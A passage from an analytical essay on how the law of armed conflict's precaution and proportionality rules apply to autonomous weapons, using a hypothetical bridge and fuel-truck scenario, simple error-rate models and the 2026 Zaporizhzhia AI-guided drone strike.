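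The strike reading also has a weakness, because harm can build up without any single attack being excessive. Two hundred strikes with 0.5 expected civilian deaths each would kill about a hundred civilians, yet each strike might pass the proportionality test. The same problem arises when human pilots fly two hundred separate missions, but a commander with autonomous weapons could order all the strikes in one morning.

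### Eight trucks and a market

Suppose the commander sends munitions to the enemy's supply route and permits eight strikes on army fuel trucks, of a model that no civilian drives. The staff expect seven of the strikes to be on open road, killing an average of 0.5 civilians each, and the eighth to be beside a market, killing six.

| What the commander weighs | Expected civilian deaths | Trucks destroyed | Deaths per truck |
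|---|---|---|---|
| The whole order | 9.5 | 8 | About 1.2 |
| The seven strikes on open road | 3.5 | 7 | 0.5 |
| The market strike | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| One strike, without knowing which it will be | About 1.2 | 1 | About 1.2 |

The law does not set how many expected deaths destroying a fuel truck can justify. But a commander who accepted up to two per truck would approve the order as a whole and refuse the market strike if it were judged alone. On the launch reading, the lower expected deaths from the seven safer strikes can therefore offset the higher number from the market strike.

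Several states' declarations seem to support adding up the strikes in this way. When Britain, Germany, Canada, Italy and others ratified the Protocol, they declared that they would judge the military advantage from an attack "as a whole and not only from isolated or particular parts". The ICRC describes this as a long-standing controversy. The Rome Statute also uses "overall" to describe the advantage that a criminal court must weigh against civilian harm.

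These states had a sensible point. In 1944 the Allies bombed targets around Calais partly to make Germany expect a landing there instead of in Normandy. Counting only the bridges and guns the raids destroyed would miss much of the reason for them.

However, the declarations are about military advantage. They do not define an attack or state that low civilian harm in one place can offset excessive harm in another. A commander can respect them and still judge the market strike separately, by comparing the six expected deaths with what destroying the eighth truck adds to the whole plan. If the enemy's tanks can keep moving on one truckload of fuel, destroying only seven trucks achieves little, and destroying the eighth may matter as much as destroying the other seven. If losing seven is enough to stop the tanks, destroying the eighth adds almost nothing, and it is hard to see how six deaths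 could be proportionate.

The commander cannot always know before launch how much military advantage each strike will bring. The ICRC observes that the advantage from destroying identical objects changes with the wider battle. For example, the eighth truck in a group may be an important target at dawn but matter very little once the other seven are destroyed.

Even if the order passes the proportionality test on the launch reading, Article 57(2)(a)(ii) still requires the commander to take feasible precautions, in his choice of means and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If he drew the boundary short of the market, he would give up one of the eight trucks but avoid six of the 9.5 expected deaths. If that was feasible and he did not do it, he probably broke this rule. The declarations about advantage do not excuse him, because the duty to minimise harm applies to proportionate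 attacks as well.

The table's last row shows how the strike reading can fail to protect the people at the market. Suppose the staff know that one strike in eight will probably happen there but cannot tell which. At launch, each strike then has the same expected toll of about 1.2 deaths. A commander who assesses each strike as a separate attack and accepts two deaths per truck would therefore approve all eight, including the one at the market.

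The ICRC avoids this by requiring commanders to assess "any and all possible strikes" throughout the area and period, which prevents them from relying on an average. The market strike is one of the possible strikes, so the order has to exclude it. This requirement protects the people at the market more than the number of attacks does. The launch reading would protect them nearly as well if it also required the commander to consider the worst strike his order allowed.

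### Who plans, and what they must verify

Article 57(2)(a) places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Sari finds that practice has since moved away from that view. The British military manual applies the duties to everyone from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Its test is whether the person has any discretion over how to carry out the attack.

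On that test, the planners include both the commander and a staff officer who decides how close to civilians a munition may strike. After launch, the munition still has to select a truck, but nobody on the commander's side has any discretion unless a radio link lets them intervene.

Sari notes that "selecting" a target could mean the commander's choice of fuel trucks as a category, the software's choice of one truck, or both. He prefers both, because military planners treat selection as a chain of steps. On that reading, target selection is never wholly automatic, even in a weapon that everyone agrees is autonomous. The International Criminal Court has described directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". Under a zone order, the commander decides on the attack but the munition completes the selection, so no single person does everything in the Court's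 description.

Sari then divides the duty of verification into four tasks. For each truck, someone or something has to gather information, assess how reliable it is, determine that this kind of truck is legally a military objective, and confirm that the vehicle in view is of that kind. The commander can make the legal determination before launch, for fuel trucks as a class. The other three tasks depend at least partly on what the munition detects later, so in his view nobody can finish verifying the targets at launch.

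He reaches the same conclusion about proportionality, which applies to an attack on a particular objective and so can't be assessed until there is one. This conclusion also affects Article 57(3), which requires an attacker who can choose between objectives offering a similar advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. If the munitions find twelve fuel trucks and may strike only eight, they should not strike any that are beside the market. Software that ranked the trucks only by how well they matched the stored description could select those trucks anyway.

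### Whether the checks belong to people alone

The ICRC wants people to complete the legal assessments when they activate the weapon, and says they cannot delegate this task to machines. Sari objects that at activation there is not yet a particular target to assess. If only people may verify a target, and they cannot do so until the weapon has found it, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti come close to accepting this conclusion because, they argue, such weapons cannot exercise the discretion that the law requires. The ICRC does not accept it, since it would allow autonomous weapons to be used against some objects.

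Sari argues that Article 57 requires people to make sure that verification happens but does not require them to do all of it themselves. He would drop the claim that people must always make the legal assessments. On his account, a machine may do some or all of the verification if it can meet the standard the law sets for people and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. But he adds that if people could feasibly check with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do "everything feasible" requires them to take part, other things being equal.

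This would often count against the commander at the bridge. If a spare operator with a working video feed would spot the repair firm's crane, leaving the check to the munition is hard to defend. But if the enemy is jamming every frequency, a human check may not be feasible.

Sari also relies on the French text of the Protocol, whose phrase for those who plan an attack, *ceux qui préparent*, need not mean natural persons. This is weak evidence, because the delegates who adopted the Protocol in 1977 were very unlikely to have had planning by software in mind, and Sari accepts elsewhere that the law of targeting places its obligations on humans. His better argument is that a person's duty does not always determine which instruments they may use to perform it.

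The ICRC rejects the charge that its position makes every autonomous weapon unlawful, replying that a person can know that every object in a group is a lawful target without seeing each one. If a fenced military road carries only the enemy's fuel trucks, and nothing else on it could set off a strike, the commander has in effect verified whichever truck the munition hits. This reply is sound, but only where exceptions are very unlikely. Sari is right that on a public road somebody or something still has to check the vehicle in view.

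### The British argument about anticipated effects

At the September 2026 talks, Britain instead emphasised that Article 57 requires judgements about expected effects and anticipated military advantage, according to the United Nations transcript. Its delegate said that armed forces then implement these judgements through "measures of control", which may apply to the weapon itself or to how and where they use it. She wanted the negotiating text to set out this connection between judgements and measures, and Japan supported her.

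On this account, the legal question is whether a person judged the likely results of the munition's choices and took measures that kept those results lawful. The munition's choice of truck is not a legal problem in itself. The wording of the proportionality rule supports this view, since it refers to harm an attacker may "expect" and advantage he "anticipates".

The argument is less convincing for the duty to verify. Forecasting an order's effects does not establish whether the vehicle in view is a fuel truck or a crane. Britain could answer that hitting the wrong vehicle is one of the effects a commander has to anticipate. That is fair, but he would then need to know how often the software confuses the two and how many cranes are likely to be in the area. He would also have to show that he could not feasibly have checked the vehicle itself.

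The British argument also does not settle how many attacks there are. A commander can anticipate the effects of the whole order or of each strike. If he assesses the whole order and relies on Britain's declaration on military advantage, he can weigh 9.5 expected deaths against eight trucks. The delegate did not claim that this would be lawful, and the control measures she described could include keeping the munitions away from the market.

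New Zealand, supported by the ICRC, had worried that the chair's draft required people to determine that a use would be lawful without requiring them to act on that determination. The British wording partly addresses this concern because it ties each judgement to a measure. But it does not establish the requirement Norway and Pakistan wanted, that the measure must work after launch.

### Cancelling an attack when the link is gone

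Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Unlike the duties on planners, it does not name who must act. In practice, it covers both the general who ordered the raid and a pilot who sees a school bus pull up beside the target.

Suppose the munitions are circling the supply route when enemy jamming cuts their link to headquarters. At 10:00 the staff learn that the enemy has handed its remaining fuel trucks to a relief agency, which is using them to supply hospitals. The staff now know that the attack should stop, but they have no way to stop it. The munitions could still break off, but they will keep attacking because the trucks look the same as before.

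When Britain ratified the Protocol, it stated that the duty to cancel an attack applies only to those who have the authority and practical possibility to do so. On that understanding, the staff have not broken the duty at 10:00. Few lawyers would want a stricter rule for ordinary weapons, because a gunner cannot call back a shell and many cruise missiles have flown for long periods with no means of recall.

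But the British understanding would also let a commander escape the duty to cancel an attack by choosing a weapon that he could not stop. The remedy probably lies in the duties that apply before launch, when he would have to justify being unable to cancel. If he had similar munitions with a link that resisted jamming, or could have waited until the jamming ended, the duty to take feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack would count heavily against launching these ones.

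Under the launch reading, the duty to cancel is broader in one respect. If all eight strikes form one attack, that attack is still under way after the first truck burns, and headquarters must suspend the remaining strikes if they would cause excessive harm. Under the strike reading, each new strike needs its own lawful basis, which leads to much the same result. The two readings therefore differ less after launch than before it, provided that someone can still intervene.

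Sari identifies three ways to meet duties that arise after launch. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who makes the judgement, but this requires a communications link. Designers can try to have the weapon judge proportionality itself, though he thinks current systems are not sophisticated enough. Or they can program it to break off the attack as soon as it detects a risk to civilians, so that no proportionality judgement is needed.

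The last of these is a built-in abort rule. States disagree about whether such rules can replace human precautions. Boulanin and colleagues report that the United States and France have suggested fail-safe and self-destruct mechanisms as ways to implement the duty of precaution. Other states, they report, hold that the duty belongs to the people who plan or decide on an attack, and that those people cannot hand the evaluation to a mechanism. They add that the same technology may place greater demands on its operators, even if it improves precautions.

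An abort rule can sometimes do what the paragraph requires. Suppose the munition must break off if its camera detects more than three people within eighty metres of a truck. When it finds the truck beside the market, it turns away, and the six people live. A person chose the rule, and it stopped the attack for the reason set out in the law. Since the paragraph does not specify who must cancel, it seems too strict to say that the duty was not met because software carried out the cancellation.

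The phrase "becomes apparent" makes this less certain. Damian Copeland, another legal scholar whom Sari cites, argues that words such as "recognise" and "doubt" elsewhere in the Protocol presuppose human thought, and one could make the same argument about "apparent". Sari answers that a system complies with the rule about doubt if it holds fire below a set level of confidence. The remaining question is whether a reasonable commander would have accepted that level.

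The practical limits are more serious than the linguistic one. If the shoppers are under awnings, the camera may detect nobody, and the strike goes ahead. A stricter rule, that the munition must break off near any civilian or civilian object, would make it much less useful, because almost every road has a wall, a parked car or a shop nearby. The rule therefore has to allow some harm, and whoever decides how much is making a proportionality judgement before launch, about trucks that nobody has yet seen.

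An abort rule can be as narrow as the Harpy's, which stops the attack only when the target radar stops transmitting. A designer can truthfully claim that the weapon has an automatic abort function, but that function does not respond to danger to civilians.

No onboard sensor would have detected that the fuel trucks now belonged to a relief agency. To be able to act on such news, the commander could set the munitions to continue attacking only while they receive a signal from headquarters every ten minutes. The staff could then cancel the attack by not sending the signal. But the enemy could also stop the attack by jamming the signal, so an army might refuse such a rule. A commander who does without the rule has to be able to say, before launch, that no news he is likely to receive that morning would make him want to cancel the attack.

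## How long an advance judgement stays sound

The chance that the commander will receive such news depends on how quickly the zone changes and how well the munition distinguishes one vehicle from another. Anyone who thinks bounds can authorise a strike, loosely or strictly, needs the judgement made before 06:00 to still be sound at 09:40. Asaro's position does not depend on this, because he would object to the strike even if the forecast were perfect.

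Two simple models help illustrate what the answer depends on. Both use invented inputs, and neither describes a real weapon or road.

### Illustration one: civilians enter a cleared zone

Suppose the brigade has cleared the rectangle around the bridge and confirmed at 06:00 that it is empty. Civilians then enter at random, with each entry independent of the others, at an average rate of *r* entries per hour. The chance that nobody has entered after *T* hours is e^(-rT), where e is about 2.718. The table uses a rate of 0.1, or one entry every ten hours on average. The last column is for a square zone with sides twice as long, which doubles the rate if entries are proportional to the length of the boundary.

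| Time since the zone was empty | Chance that nobody has entered | The same, with each side doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 82% |
| 6 hours | 55% | 30% |
| 24 hours | 9% | 1% |

If people come up from cellars that the soldiers missed, the rate of entry rises in proportion to the zone's area instead. Doubling the length of the sides then quadruples the rate, and the six-hour figure falls to 9 per cent.

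To keep the chance that the zone is still empty above 95 per cent, a commander has to renew the order about every 31 minutes. Each renewal requires looking again and finding the zone empty, because signing a fresh order without looking does not raise that chance. Renewal does not keep people out, so the chance that somebody enters before noon is still 45 per cent, but the commander learns of it within about half an hour. That helps only if he can then stop the munitions, or if each order expires before the next check.

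The formula gives the chance that nobody has entered the zone, which is lower than the chance that nobody is there if visitors leave again. If each visitor drives through in ten minutes, the chance of finding one in the zone at any given moment never rises above about 1.7 per cent, however long the order lasts. If the visitors are residents coming home to stay, that chance reaches 45 per cent by noon. Time limits therefore matter most where people are likely to return, as they did in Vietnam's free-fire zones. On a through road, the number of strikes matters more, since each one carries its own small risk of hitting a passing car.

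The commander also has to know the rate of entry. If his staff watched the road for ten hours, which is longer than many commanders would get, and saw one entry, their best estimate would be 0.1 per hour. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.56 per hour, so the chance of an empty zone at noon could be over 98 per cent or as low as 4 per cent.

### Illustration two: a recogniser meets different traffic

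Suppose the munitions' software detects 95 per cent of true targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other vehicles. A thousand vehicles pass, and the munitions strike every vehicle the software flags.

| True targets among 1,000 vehicles | Targets struck | Other vehicles struck | Share of strikes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| 20 | 19 | About 20 | 49% |

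The software is the same in every row. When targets are rare, even a small error rate among the other vehicles produces as many wrong strikes as right ones. For 92 per cent of strikes to be right again when only one vehicle in fifty is a target, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.16 per cent, or one vehicle in 600.

A test result therefore holds only for the mix of vehicles in the test. A manufacturer who tested with equal numbers of tanks and lorries could truthfully report that 98 per cent of strikes were right, and a commander who relied on that figure at a bridge full of farm traffic would be badly misled. Likewise, the commander whose test results showed one wrong strike in twenty knew what to expect only if the traffic at the bridge resembled the traffic on the test range.

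The mix of military and civilian traffic can also change while the order is in force. If the enemy's tanks withdraw at 09:00, nearly everything that crosses afterwards is civilian, and so is most of what the munitions will strike. A cap of six strikes limits the total, but at the lowest ratio in the table, about three of the six would still be wrong.

### Where war breaks the assumptions

People tend to enter a zone in bursts. When shelling starts, a whole village may leave within an hour, and a burning vehicle attracts ambulances and relatives, so a munition's own first strike can cause a rush of arrivals. Five hours at 0.1 arrivals an hour followed by one hour at 2 would leave only an 8 per cent chance that nobody had entered, compared with 55 per cent if the rate had stayed at 0.1 for all six hours.

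The recognition model treats errors on different vehicles as independent, but software that mistakes one crane for a tank will probably mistake every crane of that make. The 2 per cent could consist almost entirely of one kind of vehicle. Most mornings would then pass without a wrong strike, but if the repair firm moved its fleet, the munitions might attack all of it.

The enemy also adapts. People defending the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. If a trick like this cut detection from 95 to 50 per cent and left false flags unchanged, the share of correct strikes in the table's middle row would fall only from 92 to 86 per cent. Moving the tanks into dense civilian traffic would reduce the weapon's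 accuracy far more and do far more harm to civilians.

### Recognition outside the test conditions

Both of the recognition model's error rates can change when the weapon encounters something its training did not cover. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for detecting missiles on the ground. Its developers had trained it on images of a single missile taken at a slant. On images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. Sari suggests an instruction to hold fire below a set level of confidence as a way to respect doubt, but this would not have stopped a weapon relying on that program from firing.

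Weather can have a similar effect. In 2024 Bloomberg reported on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which was using Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects in images. People in the corps correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, and Maven closer to 60 per cent. In snow, Maven's figure could fall below 30 per cent. If a munition's detection rate fell to 30 per cent while it still wrongly flagged 2 per cent of non-targets, 79 per cent of its strikes would be right where one in five vehicles was a target, but only 23 per cent where one in fifty was.

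Civilian research shows that even small changes in images can make recognition programs less accurate. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for a standard recognition test, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of the programs they tested still dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn and colleagues rotated digital models of everyday objects that a recogniser could name in their usual positions. It misclassified 97 per cent of the possible poses, and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Images from a munition circling overhead show vehicles from angles that most photographers never use.

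Soldiers have also deliberately fooled recognition software. Paul Scharre describes a test in which US Marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot's cameras so that engineers could train its software to detect people. The Marines then had to reach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. A human sentry would surely have noticed the box, but the software detected none of the eight who tried.

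All these results are at least two years old, and vision software has improved a great deal since. But a cheap drone has a small computer, so it may still carry a much simpler recogniser than the best available. Armed forces also seldom publish how often the software flags something it should not, which is the figure that matters most to civilians.

Ukraine has been more open than most countries about its tests of last-mile guidance. In September 2026 its defence ministry required drones to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The test measures how well a drone follows a vehicle it is supposed to hit, but not how often it would attack tractors if it chose its own targets.

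Commanders who use these systems seem to know this. An analyst interviewed in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* said that Ukraine did not put ethical questions first and had no rules restricting military AI. But she said that every branch of the forces she had spoken to wanted people in the loop, because none of them trusted the technology yet.

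### Surrender and injury

There is much less evidence on whether a weapon could recognise that someone is surrendering. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* raises the question, and Ukraine's deputy defence minister answered that a human should make the final decision in such cases. No armed force appears to have published a test of whether an autonomous weapon can recognise surrender.

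People have surrendered to drones that had human operators. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloth at a drone that was spotting targets for an American battleship. In 2023, a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone. Its pilots had to work out how to take a prisoner by air, and they dropped him a note and led him to their lines. In both cases, somebody watching understood the gesture and found a way to respond.

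Software can already detect raised arms in a clear picture. Telling surrender from a wave, a throw or a trick is harder, because it depends on what happened in the previous minute and what the person does next. The munition at the bridge has a more basic problem, because its target class is a vehicle. If a tank's crew have climbed out to surrender, the tank may match the target description even better because it has stopped moving.

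Surrender also becomes more likely as an attack succeeds. Before the first strike, the crews in the column may not be considering surrender, but after two tanks burn, the remaining crews may abandon theirs. A forecast made before 06:00 is therefore likely to be least accurate for the last strikes under the order. A pause after two strikes would give the commander a second look at about the right time.

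Work on detecting injuries comes mainly from medicine. In the DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency since 2023, teams send drones and ground robots through simulated disasters to find casualties and report signs such as heavy bleeding or trouble breathing. The robots can approach, listen and spend time on one casualty, and the casualties aren't trying to hide. A diving munition has only seconds to detect an injury, and neither it nor a human gunner can see a wounded man inside a tank.

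People who recognise a surrender do not always accept it. In 2007 the crew of an American Apache helicopter in Iraq reported that two men wanted to surrender. According to a military log that WikiLeaks published, a lawyer advised that nobody could surrender to an aircraft, and the crew then killed both men.

### How often people get it wrong

A fair comparison is between the munition and the people who would otherwise do the job, and they make serious mistakes. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle. In 1994, two American fighter pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft, and shot both down, killing 26 people.

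People also make mistakes when matching a target to a description. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship in Kunduz, Afghanistan, received coordinates for a Taliban-held compound, but the coordinates led them to an open field. They found a nearby building that fitted the verbal description and attacked it. It was a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and the attack killed 42 people.

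Watching a target for longer does not always correct a mistaken judgement. On 29 August 2021 an American team in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, convinced that its driver was preparing a bomb. He worked for an aid organisation and had been loading water containers. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and a military review blamed confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Under the entry model, a fresh look is supposed to restore the commander's knowledge, but the team in Kabul grew more certain of a false belief as they watched.

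These cases do not yield an error rate, because nobody counts how often people correctly held their fire. Azmat Khan's 2021 investigation of American air strikes for The New York Times comes closer to one. At the sites she visited, misidentification played a part in 17 per cent of the incidents that harmed civilians and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. But these figures cover only strikes that went wrong, so they cannot be compared with the 2 per cent of vehicles that a recogniser wrongly flagged. Of the figures given here, only those for Maven compare people and software on the same task, and people did better.

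Some of the experts quoted in Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of a New York Times investigation, would require weapons to carry AI. An unguided bomb or an ordinary shell falls without any check on what is beneath it, so even imperfect recognition could save lives. This is a good argument for letting a recognition system call off a strike on a target a person has chosen, but not for letting it choose the target. A false match usually leaves the person's choice unchanged if the system can only call off strikes, but it can start an attack that nobody would have ordered if the system chooses targets.

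People and software can also fail together, as the Patriot crew did in 2003 when they trusted a false classification. A fault in target-recognition software is present in every munition that carries it, whereas a gunner's fatigue affects only his own shots. Armies therefore need to know how errors are distributed as well as how many there are.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the morning of 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, reported three people hurt in one of the strikes, according to УНН's *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье, есть пострадавшие*. By later that day, the authorities had counted one dead and ten hurt, and investigators had opened a war-crimes case, according to IrtaFax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*. Nobody had yet suggested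 that any of the drones had picked its own target.

The New York Times reported on 24 August that the Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators it interviewed had concluded that artificial intelligence guided a Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone, which killed three people. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48.

Operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. Someone had already trained its software to recognise objects such as propane tanks and loaded pictures of the terrain for navigation. The drone had a camera but no antenna for reaching an operator, so nobody could call it back. Local air-defence officials told the Times that Russia's tests in the city had targeted fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. Antena 3 adds that it is unclear why the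 Russians picked those targets.

As the drone approached, its software was meant to pick the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank. Its operators had already decided that a petrol station was a fit target, and the software did not choose the city, the station or the kind of object. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) relays analysts' concern that machines are now interpreting the laws of war, but no one has shown that this drone did so.

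In the terms of the bridge example, this was a very small zone order, or perhaps something closer to the attack on the column. If the operators had studied pictures of the station and knew which tanks stood there, they had arguably determined a specific group of targets, a case that the description of autonomous weapons agreed in Geneva excludes. If they knew only that petrol stations usually have tanks, they had specified only a class of targets. The Times's findings do not show which.

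The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering there. Nothing suggests that the software mistook a person or an apartment building for a propane tank. The known failure was in how the drone flew, and a drone following preset coordinates could have hit the same wall.

### What remains unproven

According to *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian independent outlet Meduza, investigators inferred that the drones were autonomous because they had no antennas, flew in a group of about six without transmitting, arrived in waves, and carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers. The data on the computer was not encrypted, so specialists could read its terrain pictures and code. They said the code showed which objects the drone would attack.

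The missing antenna proves little by itself, since a drone can follow a preset route. The Times argues that such a drone would not need an Nvidia computer, but it could use one to navigate by comparing the ground below with the stored terrain pictures. The code is much better evidence, though it shows only what the software could do. On that flight, the drone may have hit the wall before its software picked a tank as a target.

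It is also unclear which drone's computer the specialists examined. Meduza reports that Ukrainian officials say it came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but notes that the Times shows no wreckage of the drone that killed the three. The two drones whose computers reporters photographed had failed to explode in earlier attacks, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its product, but that does not establish what the software did.

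Nearly all the evidence about the fatal flight comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, whose country is at war with Russia. They may still be right, and reporters did see two of the drones, but no neutral laboratory seems to have published an examination of the code. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. According to Rzeczpospolita, she added that this is true only if the findings hold up.

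The early reports do not fully match the later account either. On the evening of 6 July, *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026) quoted the governor as saying that a drone had hit the grounds of a petrol station and damaged cars there. In the later account, the fatal drone hit the wall of an apartment building. The governor may have been speaking loosely, or about a different drone, since the Russians attacked more than one station that day.

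### Whose choice did the harm

If the later account is right, the contributions to the three deaths can be separated roughly as follows.

| What was settled | Who or what settled it | Part in the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A petrol station in a city | Operators | Sent explosives to a place where civilians live and buy fuel |
| Propane tanks as the target class | The people who trained the software | Would have endangered anyone near the tanks, but the drone did not reach them |
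| No radio link | Builders | Left nobody able to turn the drone away |
| Which tank to hit | Software, if it got that far | None known |
| The path into the wall | Navigation software, the airframe or both | Decided where the drone exploded, and so who died |

Most of the harm came from the choice of place. None of the reports mentions anything that would have made this petrol station a military objective. If nothing did, the attack was unlawful when the operators launched it, and better recognition would only have made a hit on the propane more likely, endangering people at the station instead. In another attack, a drone did reach a petrol station in the city and started a fire that burned the building and several cars, killing one person and wounding at least three, according to УНН's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье*. The article does not specify what guided the drone.

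Replacing the pilot with a machine probably changed who died, but it is much less clear that it changed how many people died. A pilot with a working video link might have seen the apartment building and flown over it, and Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy might have lived. But the same pilot might then have hit the tanks.

Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the Times that machines are making decisions to strike. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the same drone a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to follow certain objects. His description fits the evidence better, because people had decided almost everything except the last few metres of its flight.

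We can also learn very little from the strike about how long an advance judgement lasts, because the operators' judgement did not go out of date before impact. A drone covers 14 kilometres in minutes, and the neighbourhood was as full of people at launch as on impact.

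## Whether limits hold when authority passes step by step

The drone that hit an apartment wall in Zaporizhzhia may have had the same airframe, camera and computer as a drone that only follows a target its pilot has marked. Hindustan Times points out that two such drones differ in their software and in whether a person made the final decision. Because these differences are so small, one could argue for extending the software's authority in small steps. If software may steer a drone for the last 500 metres, surely it may do so for 600. If it may stay on the tank the pilot marked, it may also switch to an identical tank alongside when smoke hides the first. Each step differs little from the last, so none looks like the point where authorisation ends.

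Supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons can both use this argument. A supporter can argue that since almost everyone accepts the guided drone, a system that sets its own bounds is acceptable too. An opponent can argue that since such a system is unacceptable, armies should never have accepted the guided drone. Either may mean that no boundary exists between the two weapons, a claim about logic, or that taking one step makes the next more likely, a claim about how armies behave. The philosopher Bernard Williams drew a similar distinction in 1985 between slippery slopes where any stopping place would be arbitrary and those that end somewhere horrible.

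### Vague boundaries

This argument is a version of the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap, so repeating the step would apparently prove that a single grain is a heap. The equivalent premise for the bridge is that an order authorising strikes for some period also authorises them for one second longer. Repeating that step about 31.5 million times from the six-hour order would mean that the commander had authorised strikes for another year.

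Nobody who signs an order before dawn has judged what will be on the bridge next spring, so the premise that a judgement covering one minute also covers the next must be false somewhere. Some philosophers think there is an exact cut-off that nobody can discover, while others think the premise is very nearly true at every step and the small errors add up. Zone orders illustrate the second view. If one civilian enters a cleared zone every ten hours on average, each extra minute lowers the chance that it is still empty by only about one part in 600, but after a day the chance is down to 9 per cent, and the commander no longer knows that the zone is empty.

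A vague boundary therefore gives no reason to treat the clear cases on either side of it alike. The gunner's aimed shot has human authorisation, but a strike at the ford under bounds that no person set does not. Lawmakers often deal with vagueness by picking a number. The 30-day limit for self-destructing mines could just as well have been 29 or 31 days, but people can check a timer against any of these limits.

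The logical argument requires showing that nothing relevant changes at any step. At the bridge, something relevant changes in at least one step. When the order goes from "four of those nine vehicles" to "any vehicle that fits", nobody has looked at the target before launch, which is an all-or-nothing difference.

### What would show that one step causes the next

Someone can accept that the boundary exists and still expect last-mile guidance to lead armies across it. On this view, an army with last-mile guidance becomes more likely to let weapons choose their targets than a similar army that lacks it and faces similar pressure. The order of events is poor evidence for this causal claim. If jamming drove an army first to last-mile guidance and then to weapons that pick their own targets, refusing the guidance might not have prevented the weapons.

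Nobody can run that experiment, so the next best evidence is an observable mechanism, along with cases where an army took one step and stopped. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh catalogued such mechanisms in 2003, and two of them fit weapons well. A first step can make the next one cheaper, and it can change what people regard as normal.

### Jamming and last-mile guidance in Ukraine

Russian and Ukrainian forces jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. Last-mile guidance keeps working after the link drops, and both armies now use it routinely.

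It is also cheap. According to Hindustan Times, the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells a guidance module from $150, and claims that it raises hit rates two to five times while adding 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a drone. Even at the lowest gain and the highest added cost, each hit would cost 40 per cent less, so an army would want such a module whatever it thought about autonomous weapons.

Ukraine's defence ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September, and Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* also reports the figure. The rise is hard to interpret without the starting number. The figure counts strikes in which software guided the drone, whoever chose the target. It therefore shows how far last-mile guidance has spread, but not whether this has led to machines being given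 more authority.

The ministry's September trials likewise tested guidance rather than the choice of target. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), each of the seven firms had up to three attempts, each starting with a two-kilometre flight, and needed two hits to pass. Six passed and received purchase recommendations. The standard was not demanding, since a module that hit only half the time would have had an even chance of passing. Brave1, the government's defence-technology accelerator, wants as many units as possible to have the guidance, but soldiers will decide whether to use it on a given mission.

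There are also signs of the next step. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, uses computer vision to find and strike 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. If a unit sends one to search an area and no operator confirms the target, the unit has given an order limited to a zone, and that order covers people as well as equipment. The newspaper does not say how often units use the drone this way. It also reports that Russia is thought to use Lancet drones to strike autonomously, though it is unclear how much people are involved.

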